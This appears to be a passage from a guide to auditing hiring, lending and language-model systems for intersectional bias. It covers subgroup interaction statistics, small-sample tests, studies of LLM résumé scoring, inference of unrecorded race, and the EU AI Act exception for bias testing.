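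## Testing combinations of attributes

A paired test that swaps only sex, or only race, can miss bias against Black women. Kimberlé Crenshaw, an American legal scholar, described the same problem in discrimination law in 1989. She coined the term "intersectionality" for the way race, sex and other attributes combine.

*A Feminist Account of Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness* (Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues, 2025) retells one of Crenshaw's main cases, DeGraffenreid v. General Motors. Five Black women alleged that the company had hired no Black women before 1964, although it employed White women and Black men. It later laid off workers by seniority, so the Black women it had hired most recently were among the first to lose their jobs. The court rejected the plaintiffs' claim. It saw no sex discrimination because General Motors had hired women, and it refused to treat Black women as a "special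 class to be protected from discrimination". Crenshaw pointed out that courts treated such claims as both too specific and not specific enough.

The best-known demonstration in AI is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photo. IBM's program misclassified 0.3% of lighter-skinned men, 7.1% of lighter-skinned women, 12.0% of darker-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Checking sex alone would have revealed a problem, with an error rate of about 20% for all women, but would have greatly understated it for darker-skinned women.

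The companies released new versions, which Raji and Buolamwini tested for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17% for IBM, 4% for Face++ and under 2% for Microsoft. Amazon's program, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. In the same year NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms for a different task, identifying the person in a photo. When the algorithms searched a database, they produced more false matches for African American women.

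### Why checks on single attributes fail

Suppose a résumé screener assesses 100 people in each of four groups and selects these numbers:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Black | 40 | 60 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate checks on race and sex show no gap, but the impact ratio between the subgroups is 0.67. The gap between White men and White women is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.005). In 2018 Kearns, Neel and colleagues named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

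More often, single-attribute checks find part of the problem. Suppose the selection rates are 60% for White men, 55% for White women, 55% for Black men and 35% for Black women. White women and Black men are each 5 points behind White men. If those two gaps simply added up, the rate for Black women would be 50%. It is 35%, so 15 points belong to the combination. Statisticians call this leftover amount an interaction:

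interaction = Black women − White women − Black men + White men = 35 − 55 − 55 + 60 = −15 points

The same sum for IBM's face program predicts an error rate of 18.8% for darker-skinned women, about 16 points below the actual one.

A subgroup can be badly off even when the attributes don't interact. Suppose the rates are 60% for White men, 50% for White women, 50% for Black men and 40% for Black women. There is no interaction, because the 10-point race gap and the 10-point gender gap add up exactly to the 20-point gap between Black women and White men. An auditor should therefore report the subgroup rates as well as the interaction.

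The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the selection rate is 40% for people with neither attribute, 20% for people with only one of them, and 10% for people with both. Each attribute halves the rate, so there is no interaction when the auditor compares ratios. In percentage points, each attribute alone lowers the rate by 20, which would give people with both a rate of zero. Their actual rate is 10%, so the interaction is +10 points. Percentage points are usually the better choice because they translate directly into numbers of people, but the auditor should choose a scale before seeing the results.

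### Choosing and crossing attributes

Auditors can use the law and research on discrimination to choose which subgroups to test. New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, for example, require impact ratios for combinations of sex with race or ethnicity. If earlier audits found that employers penalise older women more than older men, the auditor has a reason to test combinations of age and sex.

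People affected by the system may name combinations that auditors would not get from a statute or a dataset. *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (Vethman, Smit and colleagues, 2025) describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a fraud-detection system wrongly targeted 26,000 families. The system especially harmed people with dual nationality, and the researchers also point to Black single mothers of Surinamese descent, whom the Dutch welfare system had long neglected. An audit by race and sex would have left out nationality and single parenthood.

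Any choice of subgroups can be disputed. Mirsch and colleagues cite the philosopher Kong's dilemma that an auditor must either keep dividing people into finer categories forever or stop at an arbitrary point. Writing down a reason for each subgroup in advance does not resolve this dilemma, but it lets others challenge the choice. A short list also needs a milder correction for multiple tests.

In a paired test, the auditor makes one version of each file for every combination of attributes. Two races and two sexes require four versions, and adding three ages makes 12. Suppose one résumé scores 70 with a White man's name, 71 with a White woman's, 68 with a Black man's and 64 with a Black woman's. Its interaction is 64 − 71 − 68 + 70, or −5 points. The auditor calculates this for every résumé and tests whether the average differs from zero. An auditor who changes only one attribute at a time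 cannot calculate this figure. Mirsch and colleagues cite research suggesting that SHAP, a popular tool that explains a model's predictions feature by feature, underestimates subgroup bias for a similar reason.

Detecting an interaction takes a lot of data because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four rates. In recorded outcomes with groups of equal size, its standard error is about twice that of an overall race or sex gap, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many people. In the example with rates of 60%, 55%, 55% and 35%, 100 people per group would give a 95% confidence interval for the interaction of about −34 to +4 points, which includes zero. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 335 people per group. The 25-point gap between Black women and White men is statistically significant even with 100 per group (p < 0.001). The auditor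 could therefore show that Black women do worse than White men without knowing whether the disadvantages of race and sex merely add up.

### Searching for subgroups nobody listed

An auditor can also search the data for subgroups that nobody thought to test. Suppose there are five attributes with 2, 5, 4, 2 and 3 possible values. To define a subgroup, the auditor either picks a value for each attribute or ignores it, which gives 3 × 6 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,080 possibilities, counting the whole population as one. A computer can check them all, but with 20 yes-or-no attributes there are about 3.5 billion.

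Kearns and colleagues proposed a way to search without checking every subgroup. They score each one by multiplying its gap by its size:

score = |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate| × subgroup's share of the population

A system passes if no subgroup scores above a chosen limit. The auditor can treat the search for high-scoring subgroups as a prediction problem. Suppose the overall selection rate is 40%. The auditor gives each rejected person a value of 0.4 and each selected person a value of −0.6. A disadvantaged subgroup's score is the sum of its members' values divided by the number of people in the whole population. The auditor then trains a simple model to predict rejections from protected attributes alone, using these values as weights. The people the model marks as likely rejections form the candidate subgroup. To find favoured subgroups, the auditor reverses the signs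 of the values.

The search is hard because the auditor must find the best rule among an enormous number. Kearns and colleagues proved that it is as hard as a well-known problem in learning theory, finding a rule that predicts noisy labels even slightly better than chance. For many families of rules, there is no known efficient method that works on every dataset. Ordinary machine-learning software often finds subgroups that the system treats unfairly, but some may exist even when the software finds none.

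*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes a newer measure, Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy, which needs less data. It compares two populations, such as selected and rejected applicants, and finds the subgroup whose share differs most between them. The measure is zero if each subgroup's share is the same in both populations.

Any search through 1,080 subgroups will turn up one that looks badly treated, even in data without bias. The auditor should search half of the data, then test any subgroup that looks badly treated on the other half.

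Multiplying by size also gives little weight to large gaps in small subgroups. A 30-point gap for 1% of people scores 0.003, while a 2-point gap for half of them scores 0.01. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, quote a warning that the measure may therefore fail to protect small subgroups, even from very unfair treatment.

### When subgroups are small

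Crossing all five attributes in the example gives 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 240 cells. In a sample of 10,000 people, the average cell holds about 42, but many will hold far fewer because some values are rare. For a cell of 20 people with a selection rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±22 percentage points. Cutting the margin to ±5 points requires about 384 people in each cell, or more than 92,000 in total, even if people are spread evenly across the cells.

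The largest gaps in *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' risk of disease, came from combinations of attributes. For race crossed with insurance, the equal opportunity difference averaged 0.70 across diseases, more than for any single attribute. But the smallest subgroups had only 30 to 45 patients. The researchers had not set a minimum subgroup size in advance, so they did not test these gaps for significance or claim them as findings.

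That caution is sensible because the widest gap among many small groups will be large even without bias. If the true rate is 50% everywhere, two groups of 40 people will differ by about 9 points on average, and the highest and lowest of 12 such groups will differ by about 26.

An audit with a large overall sample can still miss a high failure rate in a small subgroup. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates this for a system that is allowed to fail at most 5% of the time. The system fails 15% of the time for a subgroup that makes up 1% of users and 2% of the time for everyone else, so its overall failure rate is 2.1%. It would pass an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time and an audit of 1,600 cases almost always. The smaller audit includes only about four people from the subgroup, so it provides almost no evidence about them. Even if the failure rate for a subgroup of that size were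 acceptable, an auditor would need 31,200 cases to have an 80% chance of certifying the system for that subgroup.

The figure of 31,200 assumes that the auditor samples each group in proportion to its size. Only about 312 of those users belong to the subgroup, so seeking out its members directly requires far fewer people. In a paired test of a language model, the auditor can create 312 cases for the subgroup. Small numbers are therefore mainly a problem for audits of recorded outcomes, though invented cases may not resemble the subgroup's real files.

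### Tests that adjust to size

Many audits flag any gap above a fixed limit, such as 10 points, whether the subgroup has 20 members or 20,000. Ferrara and colleagues instead choose a statistical test based on how many people were selected and rejected inside and outside the subgroup. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a large-sample test similar to the z-test.

Otherwise they use a Bayesian test, which starts by treating all selection rates as equally likely and then uses the data to work out which are plausible. A computer draws many pairs of plausible rates, one for the subgroup and one for everyone else, and calculates the gap in each pair. If the middle 95% of these gaps excludes zero, the test finds a violation. Suppose a system selects half of a large population but only 5 of 20 people in a subgroup. The subgroup's plausible rates run from 11% to 47%, all below 50%, so the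 test finds a violation. If the system selects 6 of the 20, the range is 15% to 52%, which includes 50%, so the test does not find a violation.

Ferrara and colleagues compared this approach with a fixed limit of 10 points on two standard datasets, one of criminal defendants and one of census records. They randomly split each dataset 20 times. For one small subgroup of defendants, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in about half of the splits, while the new test gave the same result in all 20. For one large subgroup in the census data, the new test detected a gap that the fixed limit missed.

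They also calculated how large a subgroup must be for any result to count as evidence. If a system rejects half of everyone, it must reject at least 9 members of a subgroup of 10 before the test reports a disadvantage. If it rejects 90% of everyone, as a popular employer might, the subgroup needs at least 35 members, and at that size the system must have rejected all of them.

Those limits apply to a single test. By the same calculation, a Bonferroni correction for 240 cells raises the minimum cell size from 35 people to about 87, roughly twice the average in the sample of 10,000. The test could not detect bias in an average-sized cell even if the system rejected everyone in it. This calculation is worth doing before testing every cell.

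### Borrowing information from other groups

Partial pooling is a compromise between trusting a small subgroup's own rate and ignoring it. The auditor first predicts the rate from the single attributes, then takes a weighted average:

estimate = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × predicted rate, where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the subgroup's size, and k depends on how much true rates usually differ from the predictions. If they typically differ by about 5 percentage points, and rates are near 50%, k is about 100. Suppose the prediction is 50% and the observed rate is 30%. For a subgroup of 20 people, the observed rate gets a weight of one-sixth, so the estimate is 47%. For a subgroup of 400, it gets a weight of 0.8, so the estimate is 34%.

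Partial pooling prevents many false alarms, and across all subgroups it usually gives more accurate estimates than the raw rates. But it will also make a small subgroup that the system treats badly look almost normal. The auditor should therefore print the raw rate and the subgroup's size beside every pooled estimate.

### Subgroups too small to certify

Some subgroups are too small for an auditor to show whether a system is biased against them. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) accounts for this in a fairness score by counting only the part of each gap that exceeds the margin of sampling error. For example, a 20-point gap counts as 15 if the margin is 5 points and as zero if the margin is 22.

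The researchers applied this approach to gaps in true positive rates. In a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, they could certify a gap in an average of only 0.3 of about 31 subgroups after correcting for multiple tests. In the data on criminal defendants, they could certify gaps in 27 of 35 subgroups. The researchers acknowledge that their method may fail to certify a real disparity in a small subgroup, and that it then does little to correct it.

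Trying to correct every apparent gap can also make a model's predictions worse. When the researchers removed the filter for sampling error and set a strong penalty for unfairness, the German model's log loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from about 0.53 to 0.69. A model that gave every borrower a 50% chance of repaying would also score 0.69.

This is a good reason not to adjust a model to fit noise, but it doesn't justify leaving small subgroups out of an audit. Himmelreich and colleagues, whom Mirsch and colleagues cite, object that such groups often suffer the worst injustices. An auditor therefore needs three possible verdicts: a gap, a difference that an equivalence test shows to be negligible, or undecided. The results should list each undecided subgroup by name and size, and the auditor can follow up with targeted sampling, paired tests or a close reading of individual cases.

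### Language models and résumés

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. The résumés were for 20 entry-level jobs, with randomly assigned work histories and names. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower.

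Being Black lowered men's scores by 0.30 points but raised women's by 0.16. A check on race alone would have nearly missed these effects because they partly cancelled. Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below White applicants, a difference that was not significant at the usual level. If the separate race and gender gaps simply added up, Black women would have scored 0.08 points below White men. They scored about 0.38 points above them, so the interaction was about +0.46.

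These differences are small, but they can matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted scores of 80 or more, about 35% of applicants would pass. Compared with White men, the chance of passing would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women, 1.4 higher for White women and 1.4 lower for Black men. If the groups were equal in size, the impact ratio for Black men would be about 0.91, well above four-fifths. Adding a full job advert to the prompt, with or without an equal-opportunity statement, did not change the pattern.

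The researchers later tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as well. Their summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), reports that all five models favoured women and most scored Black men below White men. It also estimates effects on hundreds of thousands of American workers, but the estimate assumes that employers use the models' scores in a particular way, which the experiment did not test.

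Other résumé audits have found biases in different directions. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) summarise their 2024 audit of models that match résumés to job descriptions. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of tests, and Black men fared especially badly. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. They suspect this resulted from developers' attempts to train bias out of the models.

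These studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Two of them found a disadvantage for Black men, which is a good reason to test that subgroup, but all five models that An and colleagues tested are now old. Vohra and Ravikiran's 2026 audit of five models found no significant effect of names in any of its planned comparisons.

### Adding a second attribute

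Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, built a much broader test by adding attributes to existing bias benchmarks. For example, an item about a "female employee" might become one about an "older female employee", with the rest unchanged. They gave the resulting 479,066 new items to ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Experts approved 93.5% of a sample, so roughly 31,000 of the items may be flawed.

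In one task, the models judged whether a text was biased. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of biased texts that a model flags with the share of flagged texts that are actually biased. A perfect score is 1. On texts about gender, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.47. Adding "White" lowered its score to 0.35, while adding "Black" raised it to 0.64.

Averages hid many changes in individual answers. When the researchers added "Black" to the same texts, GPT-5 mini got 17% of its previously correct answers wrong but corrected 52% of its previous mistakes. Some of these changes may only reflect sensitivity to wording.

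The researchers checked whether inserting any extra word could explain the change in average scores on another task, which was to choose the less biased of several options. Across five models, adding "Black" raised F1 by an average of 0.10 and "White" by 0.02, while the neutral word "standing" lowered it by 0.01, so an extra word alone does not explain the average effect of "Black". However, three of the models account for nearly all of that effect, and the scores of the two Qwen3 models hardly changed.

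When the models continued a text about gender, adding "White" made the continuations more biased for all ten models, by 1 to 11 points on a 100-point scale scored by GPT-5.2. Adding "Black" raised the score for six models and lowered it for four. The researchers also had DeepSeek V4 Pro score the same continuations, and they list its results for six of the ten models. Its scores also rose with "White" for all six. But they fell with "Black" for all six, including four for which GPT-5.2's scores had risen. The finding about "White" is therefore much firmer than the one about "Black".

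The benchmark shows that a model's result on one attribute may not hold when a text mentions another. It does not show whether the attributes interact, because adding "Black" might have the same effect on texts about men, women or people of unstated sex. Testing for an interaction would take four versions of each text: one with neither attribute, one with each attribute alone, and one with both.

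### Giving a model a character

*Invisible Influences* (Arimanda, Muthiah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's bias changes when it plays a character. The researchers asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3n five questions, such as what makes someone suitable for leadership. The models answered normally and as six characters, among them a Black woman with a disability in corporate America and a young male gamer. The researchers then used another language model to measure how closely the wording of each answer matched stereotypes.

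Their index of sensitivity to the character reached 0.163 for GPT-4o and 0.093 for Gemma 3n. These shifts did not appear in scores from neutral prompts, so a model that will play a role when deployed needs to be tested in that role.

The evidence about particular combinations is weak. Each character differs from the others in several ways, so the study cannot show which attributes caused a shift. The researchers classed three characters as socially advantaged, but this is debatable for one of them, an unemployed man from a poor rural background. They chose six categories of bias partly because these had scored highest among 20, so the results probably exaggerate what is typical. They describe their set of 260 test sentences as a proof of concept and do not use it to estimate how common bias is.

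### The structures behind the numbers

Many scholars object that subgroup statistics capture only a small part of what Crenshaw described. In the General Motors layoffs, for example, an auditor who compared workers with the same seniority might have found that the company treated Black women exactly like everyone else. The harm came from applying a seniority rule after years of refusing to hire them, and no comparison within the layoffs would have revealed that history.

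Vethman and colleagues describe Kong's version of this objection, which is that comparing groups by race and sex directs attention to people's attributes instead of to racism and sexism, and treats fairness as only a matter of who gets what. Equal error rates can also have unequal consequences. Mirsch and colleagues note that a refused loan may be an inconvenience for a wealthy applicant and a disaster for someone with no other options. Vethman and colleagues ask whether a Black woman whom the police have racially profiled would care that a face-recognition system's errors were now more equal if she had little chance to contest them.

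These objections show that subgroup statistics are insufficient, but not that auditors should do without them. The women in DeGraffenreid wanted the court to consider how General Motors had treated Black women as a group, which is what a subgroup comparison does. The lower error rates after *Gender Shades* suggest that statistics can also help to change a product. That study was more than a technical exercise because, as Vethman and colleagues point out, Buolamwini and Gebru began with the social context and questioned how others might use their measurements.

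Vethman and colleagues propose widening the audit. They drew 206 recommendations from 63 research papers and grouped them into five themes, including working with other disciplines, sharing ownership of a project with affected communities, and examining who holds power over the system. They discussed these with 27 people at a workshop and ran a survey. Participants found the advice useful but worried that they did not know enough to follow it. The researchers did not test whether following the advice leads to fairer systems.

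Mirsch and colleagues add that sometimes the right decision is not to deploy a system at all. An auditor seldom has the authority to make that decision, but can collect evidence to inform it. For each subgroup, the auditor can ask how a wrong decision harms people, whether they can appeal, and how long an appeal takes. If a benefits system wrongly stops payments to 3% of claimants in every subgroup, the error rates are equal, but a single mother without savings may lose her home before anyone hears her appeal.

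## Auditing when group membership is not recorded

In a paired test, the auditor decides which group each invented applicant belongs to. Comparing real outcomes across groups is harder, because many organisations do not know their applicants' race, religion or sexuality.

The law sometimes prevents organisations from asking about group membership. American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, and *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) notes that this hinders regulators and lenders' compliance staff when they check other loans for bias. In the EU, organisations may process data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation only in limited circumstances. Some applicants also decline to answer and some employers choose not to ask, both of which left gaps in the pymetrics records. Some organisations avoid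 collecting the data because they assume that a system cannot discriminate on information it never receives.

### Fairness through unawareness

Researchers call this assumption fairness through unawareness. It fails because other features can act as proxies for group membership. Several features together may reveal a lot about a person's sex, even when each one reveals little on its own.

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness Setting*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) measured this with American census records from 1994. After they removed sex and marital status, a classifier could still identify 85% of people's sex correctly. This is unsurprising because the data also include a column for family relationship, with entries such as "husband" and "wife". The researchers then removed age, race and every feature that had a correlation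 above 0.35 with a protected attribute. Six features remained, including occupation, education and weekly working hours. The classifier was still right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing "man".

Ignoring an attribute can even harm everyone involved, as a lending example in *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) shows. Suppose that people who have stayed with one employer repay 80% of the time in group A but 20% in group B, and that the rates are reversed for people who change jobs often. A lender needs a 60% chance of repayment to break even. If it knows each applicant's group, it can lend to the reliable borrowers in both. If it does not, and the groups are equally large, every applicant appears to have a 50% chance of repaying and nobody gets a loan. The law may forbid the lender to use group membership this way, but an organisation can keep the labels for testing without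 giving them to the model.

### Asking people and linking records

When group membership is not recorded, an auditor can ask for it, link to records that contain it, infer it, or report the range of gaps between groups that is consistent with the data, in that order of preference.

Asking applicants which groups they belong to is the best method because people know their own identity. The organisation should explain the purpose, ask before applicants learn the decision, and store the answers where decision-makers cannot see them. The main drawback is that some people will refuse to answer. If applicants who expect discrimination are less willing to answer, the gap in selection rates among those who do may be smaller than the gap among all applicants. The auditor can partly check for this by comparing the selection rates of people who answered and people who did not.

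Applicants may be more willing to disclose their group membership to an independent body than to a lender. In a trusted third-party arrangement, that body holds the group labels, and the lender sends it decisions identified by code numbers. The third party matches decisions to labels and returns only each group's selection rate, leaving out groups so small that a rate would identify someone. This arrangement costs money and creates another database to protect.

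Another dataset may already record group membership. Some American states, for example, record race when people register to vote. Linking the audited records to such a dataset avoids a new questionnaire, but it produces some false matches and leaves out anyone the dataset doesn't cover, such as non-citizens in the case of voter rolls. People also gave that information for a different purpose.

### Inferring race from a surname and address

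The best-known method of inference is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers have used widely to study racial disparities in American health care. It combines two census tables. Suppose an applicant's surname and address give the following figures, with only two races for simplicity:

1. Look up the surname. Of the people who have it, 40% are Black and 60% are White.
2. Look up the neighbourhood. It is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans.
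3. Multiply the two figures for each race, which gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White.
4. Divide each result by their total, 2.2. The applicant has a 73% probability of being Black and a 27% probability of being White.

In symbols,

P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. It also needs census tables of race by surname and area, which many European countries do not have. *Auditing fairness under unawareness through counterfactual reasoning* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) notes that Native American and multiracial people remain hard to identify from surname and residence.

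The auditor can then assign each person to a group if the probability passes a cut-off, such as 80%, which would leave this applicant out. Cornacchia and colleagues, summarising *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), report that the error in the estimated gap depends on the cut-off. The auditor can instead weight people by their probabilities, so that this applicant adds 0.73 to the Black total and 0.27 to the White total. Weighting uses everyone's data, but it gives the same probabilities to everybody with the same surname and neighbourhood. If a lender favours White applicants over Black neighbours who share their surname, the weighted estimate misses that part of the gap.

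### How labelling errors distort the gap

Suppose 80% of the people labelled A and 20% of those labelled B truly belong to group A. A lender approves 60% of A and 50% of B. If labelling errors are unrelated to approval within each true group, the approval rate for people labelled A is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%

and for people labelled B it is

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 50% = 52%

The true gap of 10 points appears as 6. In general,

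apparent gap = (share of labelled A who are truly A − share of labelled B who are truly A) × true gap

An auditor who knows both shares can recover the true gap by dividing the apparent gap by the difference between the shares, here 0.6. This also divides the margin of error by 0.6, so the audit needs about 2.8 times as many people for the same precision. The shares must be estimated from people like the applicants, because a method that works well on the whole population may work badly on a lender's customers.

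The correction fails when labelling errors are related to outcomes. A method based on addresses tends to mislabel Black people who live in mostly White suburbs, and they may also be richer and more likely to get loans. Suppose there are 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants, and the method mislabels 200 of each. In every row below, the lender approves 60% of White applicants and 50% of Black applicants:

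| Pattern of errors | White, labelled White | White, labelled Black | Black, labelled Black | Black, labelled White | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to approval | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 6 points |
| Mislabelled Black applicants do better, mislabelled White applicants worse | 65% | 40% | 45% | 70% | 22 points |
| Mislabelled Black applicants do worse, mislabelled White applicants better | 55% | 80% | 55% | 30% | −10 points |

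The same true gap can therefore appear more than twice as large or seem to favour the other group. Dividing by 0.6 would make both errors worse. The 2019 paper on data combination cites research showing that BISG gives biased estimates of disparities, though it is better than earlier methods. Before relying on inferred labels, an auditor should collect true labels for a sample and check whether mislabelled people have unusual outcomes.

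### Reporting a range

The same 2019 paper shows that proxies alone generally cannot identify the exact disparity. Without a labelled sample, an auditor can instead report bounds, which are the smallest and largest disparities consistent with the data.

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from each of two areas. The auditor knows that 90 applicants in the first area are Black and 10 are White, and that the numbers are reversed in the second. The lender approves 40 people in the first area and 60 in the second, but the auditor does not know which ones.

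In the first area, at least 30 of the 40 approvals must have gone to Black applicants, because only 10 applicants there are White. In the second, the lender could have approved anywhere from none to all 10 of the Black applicants. It therefore approved between 30 and 50 of the 100 Black applicants, and the other 50 to 70 of its 100 approvals went to White applicants. The gap in approval rates is between 0 and 40 percentage points in favour of White applicants. Weighting would give a single figure of 16 points and hide this uncertainty.

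These bounds are useful because the two areas are so segregated. If each area were half Black and half White, the gap could be anything from 80 points in favour of White applicants to 80 points in favour of Black applicants. An extra assumption can narrow the range. In the segregated example, if the auditor can justify assuming that neither area has a higher approval rate for Black applicants than for White ones, the gap must be at least 16 points. The report should state any such assumption beside the result. It should also allow for sampling error and errors in each area's estimated make-up, both of which are left out of the example.

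### Checking which group an approved profile resembles

Cornacchia and colleagues developed a different test to find proxies in the decision model. They search for small changes to a person's profile that would turn a refusal into an approval, then check whether the changed profile resembles that of someone in another group. Unlike a causal counterfactual, the test never changes the person's sex or race.

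It uses three programs. The first is the decision model under audit, which does not receive the protected attribute. The second is a classifier that predicts the attribute from the same features. The third, an open-source Microsoft tool called DiCE, generates up to 100 altered profiles for each refused person. DiCE searches for profiles that the decision model would approve, that stay close to the original, and that differ from one another.

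Cornacchia and colleagues give the example of Mary, whom a bank refuses a loan. The tool produces seven altered profiles that the bank's model would approve, and the classifier labels five of them as male. Her score for "counterfactual flips" is therefore 5/7, or 71%. For a person x with k altered profiles c₁ to cₖ and a classifier f,

flips(x) = (number of profiles for which f(cᵢ) ≠ f(x)) / k

The researchers average this score over the refused members of each group and compare the averages. They treat it as a sign of bias if refused women usually have to look like men to gain approval, but refused men rarely have to look like women.

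Cornacchia and colleagues tested seven ordinary decision models and three designed to reduce bias. They used census records of about 45,000 people, with an income above $50,000 as the favourable outcome, data on about 2,000 American communities, and records of 1,000 German borrowers. The table gives the difference in flips between the disadvantaged and advantaged groups for the seven ordinary models, using DiCE's "genetic" search, which creates new combinations of features:

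| Data | Groups compared | Accuracy of the group classifier | Accuracy of always guessing the larger group | Difference in flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Women and men | 85% | 68% | 67 to 74 points |
| Census, six features only | Women and men | 74% | 68% | 18 to 92 points |
| Communities | Other races and White | 95% | 58% | 70 to 82 points |
| German loans | Women and men | 69% | 69% | 4 to 39 points |

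On the fuller census data, the models' true positive rates for men and women differed by only 2 to 8 points. The flips could reflect a bias that this standard measure barely detects, but a large difference in flips can also occur without a faulty model. In the census test set, 954 of the 1,121 people with high incomes were men. If the tool picked altered profiles at random from these high earners, about 85% of women's altered profiles would be male and 15% of men's would be female, a difference of 70 points. Even a perfect predictor of income could therefore score badly. The flips show that approved profiles tend to look male, but not whether the features responsible are a fair basis for the decision.

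Results also depend on how the tool searches. One debiased model had a difference of 8 points on the fuller census data with the genetic search, but 54 points when the tool looked for similar real people in the dataset. In the journal version of the study, random changes produced few flips. An auditor should try more than one search method and report the results of each.

The method's main weakness is the group classifier, whose accuracy the researchers call crucial. On the German data, it did no better than always guessing "man". The journal version's figures imply that it recognised only 6 of the 31 women in the test set. Because the calculation includes only refused people whose sex the classifier identified correctly, each model's result for women was based on at most two women, and two models had none. The German results therefore provide almost no evidence about bias against women.

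On the census and community data, replacing the classifier with two other types changed the results much less. That is reassuring, but all three were trained on the same records and could make the same mistakes on altered profiles that resemble no real person. Training the classifier requires data on people whose group is known, so an auditor with no group labels would need a labelled dataset with the same features.

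The test is more useful for finding proxies worth investigating. The researchers measured how strongly changes in each feature were associated with changes in the predicted probability of being male. In the six-feature census data, longer working hours raised that probability and clerical work lowered it. An auditor could then ask whether the employer or lender has a good reason to use those features.

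### The ethics of guessing

Inferring someone's race creates a sensitive record, sometimes about a person who chose not to disclose their race. The record may be wrong, and someone could steal it or use it for another purpose. But if auditors don't infer race, a lender that discriminates through postcodes may escape detection. Inference is easiest to defend when asking people directly has failed, the auditor publishes only group totals, and nobody can use the individual guesses to make decisions.

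Some methods avoid individual labels. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) estimates group-level gaps using quantification, a way to estimate how common a group is without trying to identify its members. Suppose an auditor estimates that women make up 30% of a lender's 400 approved applicants and 50% of its 600 refused ones. By that estimate, the lender approved 120 of 420 women (29%) and 280 of 580 men (48%).

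Guessing sexuality is much harder to justify. People who are exposed can lose their jobs, their families or, in some countries, their freedom. The guesses are also poor evidence. Suppose 4% of 10,000 applicants are gay, and a classifier is right about 90% of gay people and 90% of everyone else. It will correctly label 360 people as gay and wrongly label 960 others, so only 27% of those it labels gay are gay. Even if the errors are unrelated to decisions, a true gap of 10 points between gay applicants and others will appear as less than 3. A voluntary survey or a paired test with invented applicants is safer and more informative.

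### The EU exception for bias testing

The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and organisations that use AI. The extension allows testing but does not require it, and applies only where the bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

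The processing must be "strictly necessary". The EU's data protection bodies had recommended keeping that standard in January, according to the National Law Review, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the final agreement reinstated it. Existing data protection law still applies, and the organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively.
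- Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and strong security protects it, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
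- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The exception concerns the "special categories" in EU data protection law, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so an auditor can compare men with women under the ordinary rules for personal data.

Under the first condition, an auditor should consider paired tests with invented applicants before asking for real people's ethnicity. Those tests cannot measure real selection rates, so an auditor who needs those rates has a stronger case for using the exception.

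The ban on access by other parties makes it difficult to use a trusted third party, because a company that relies on Article 4a apparently cannot send its ethnicity records to an outside auditor. The third party could instead collect the information itself with each person's explicit consent, which is a separate legal basis, and return only group totals to the company.

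## Indirect tests for bias a model does not express openly

An auditor can test a language model with invented people, whose groups are known, but has to decide how openly to mention the group. Direct questions about groups now reveal little. Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 unanswerable questions from a standard bias test, such as which of two unemployed people had not worked hard enough to keep a job. In 98% of cases, GPT-4 correctly answered that it did not have enough information.

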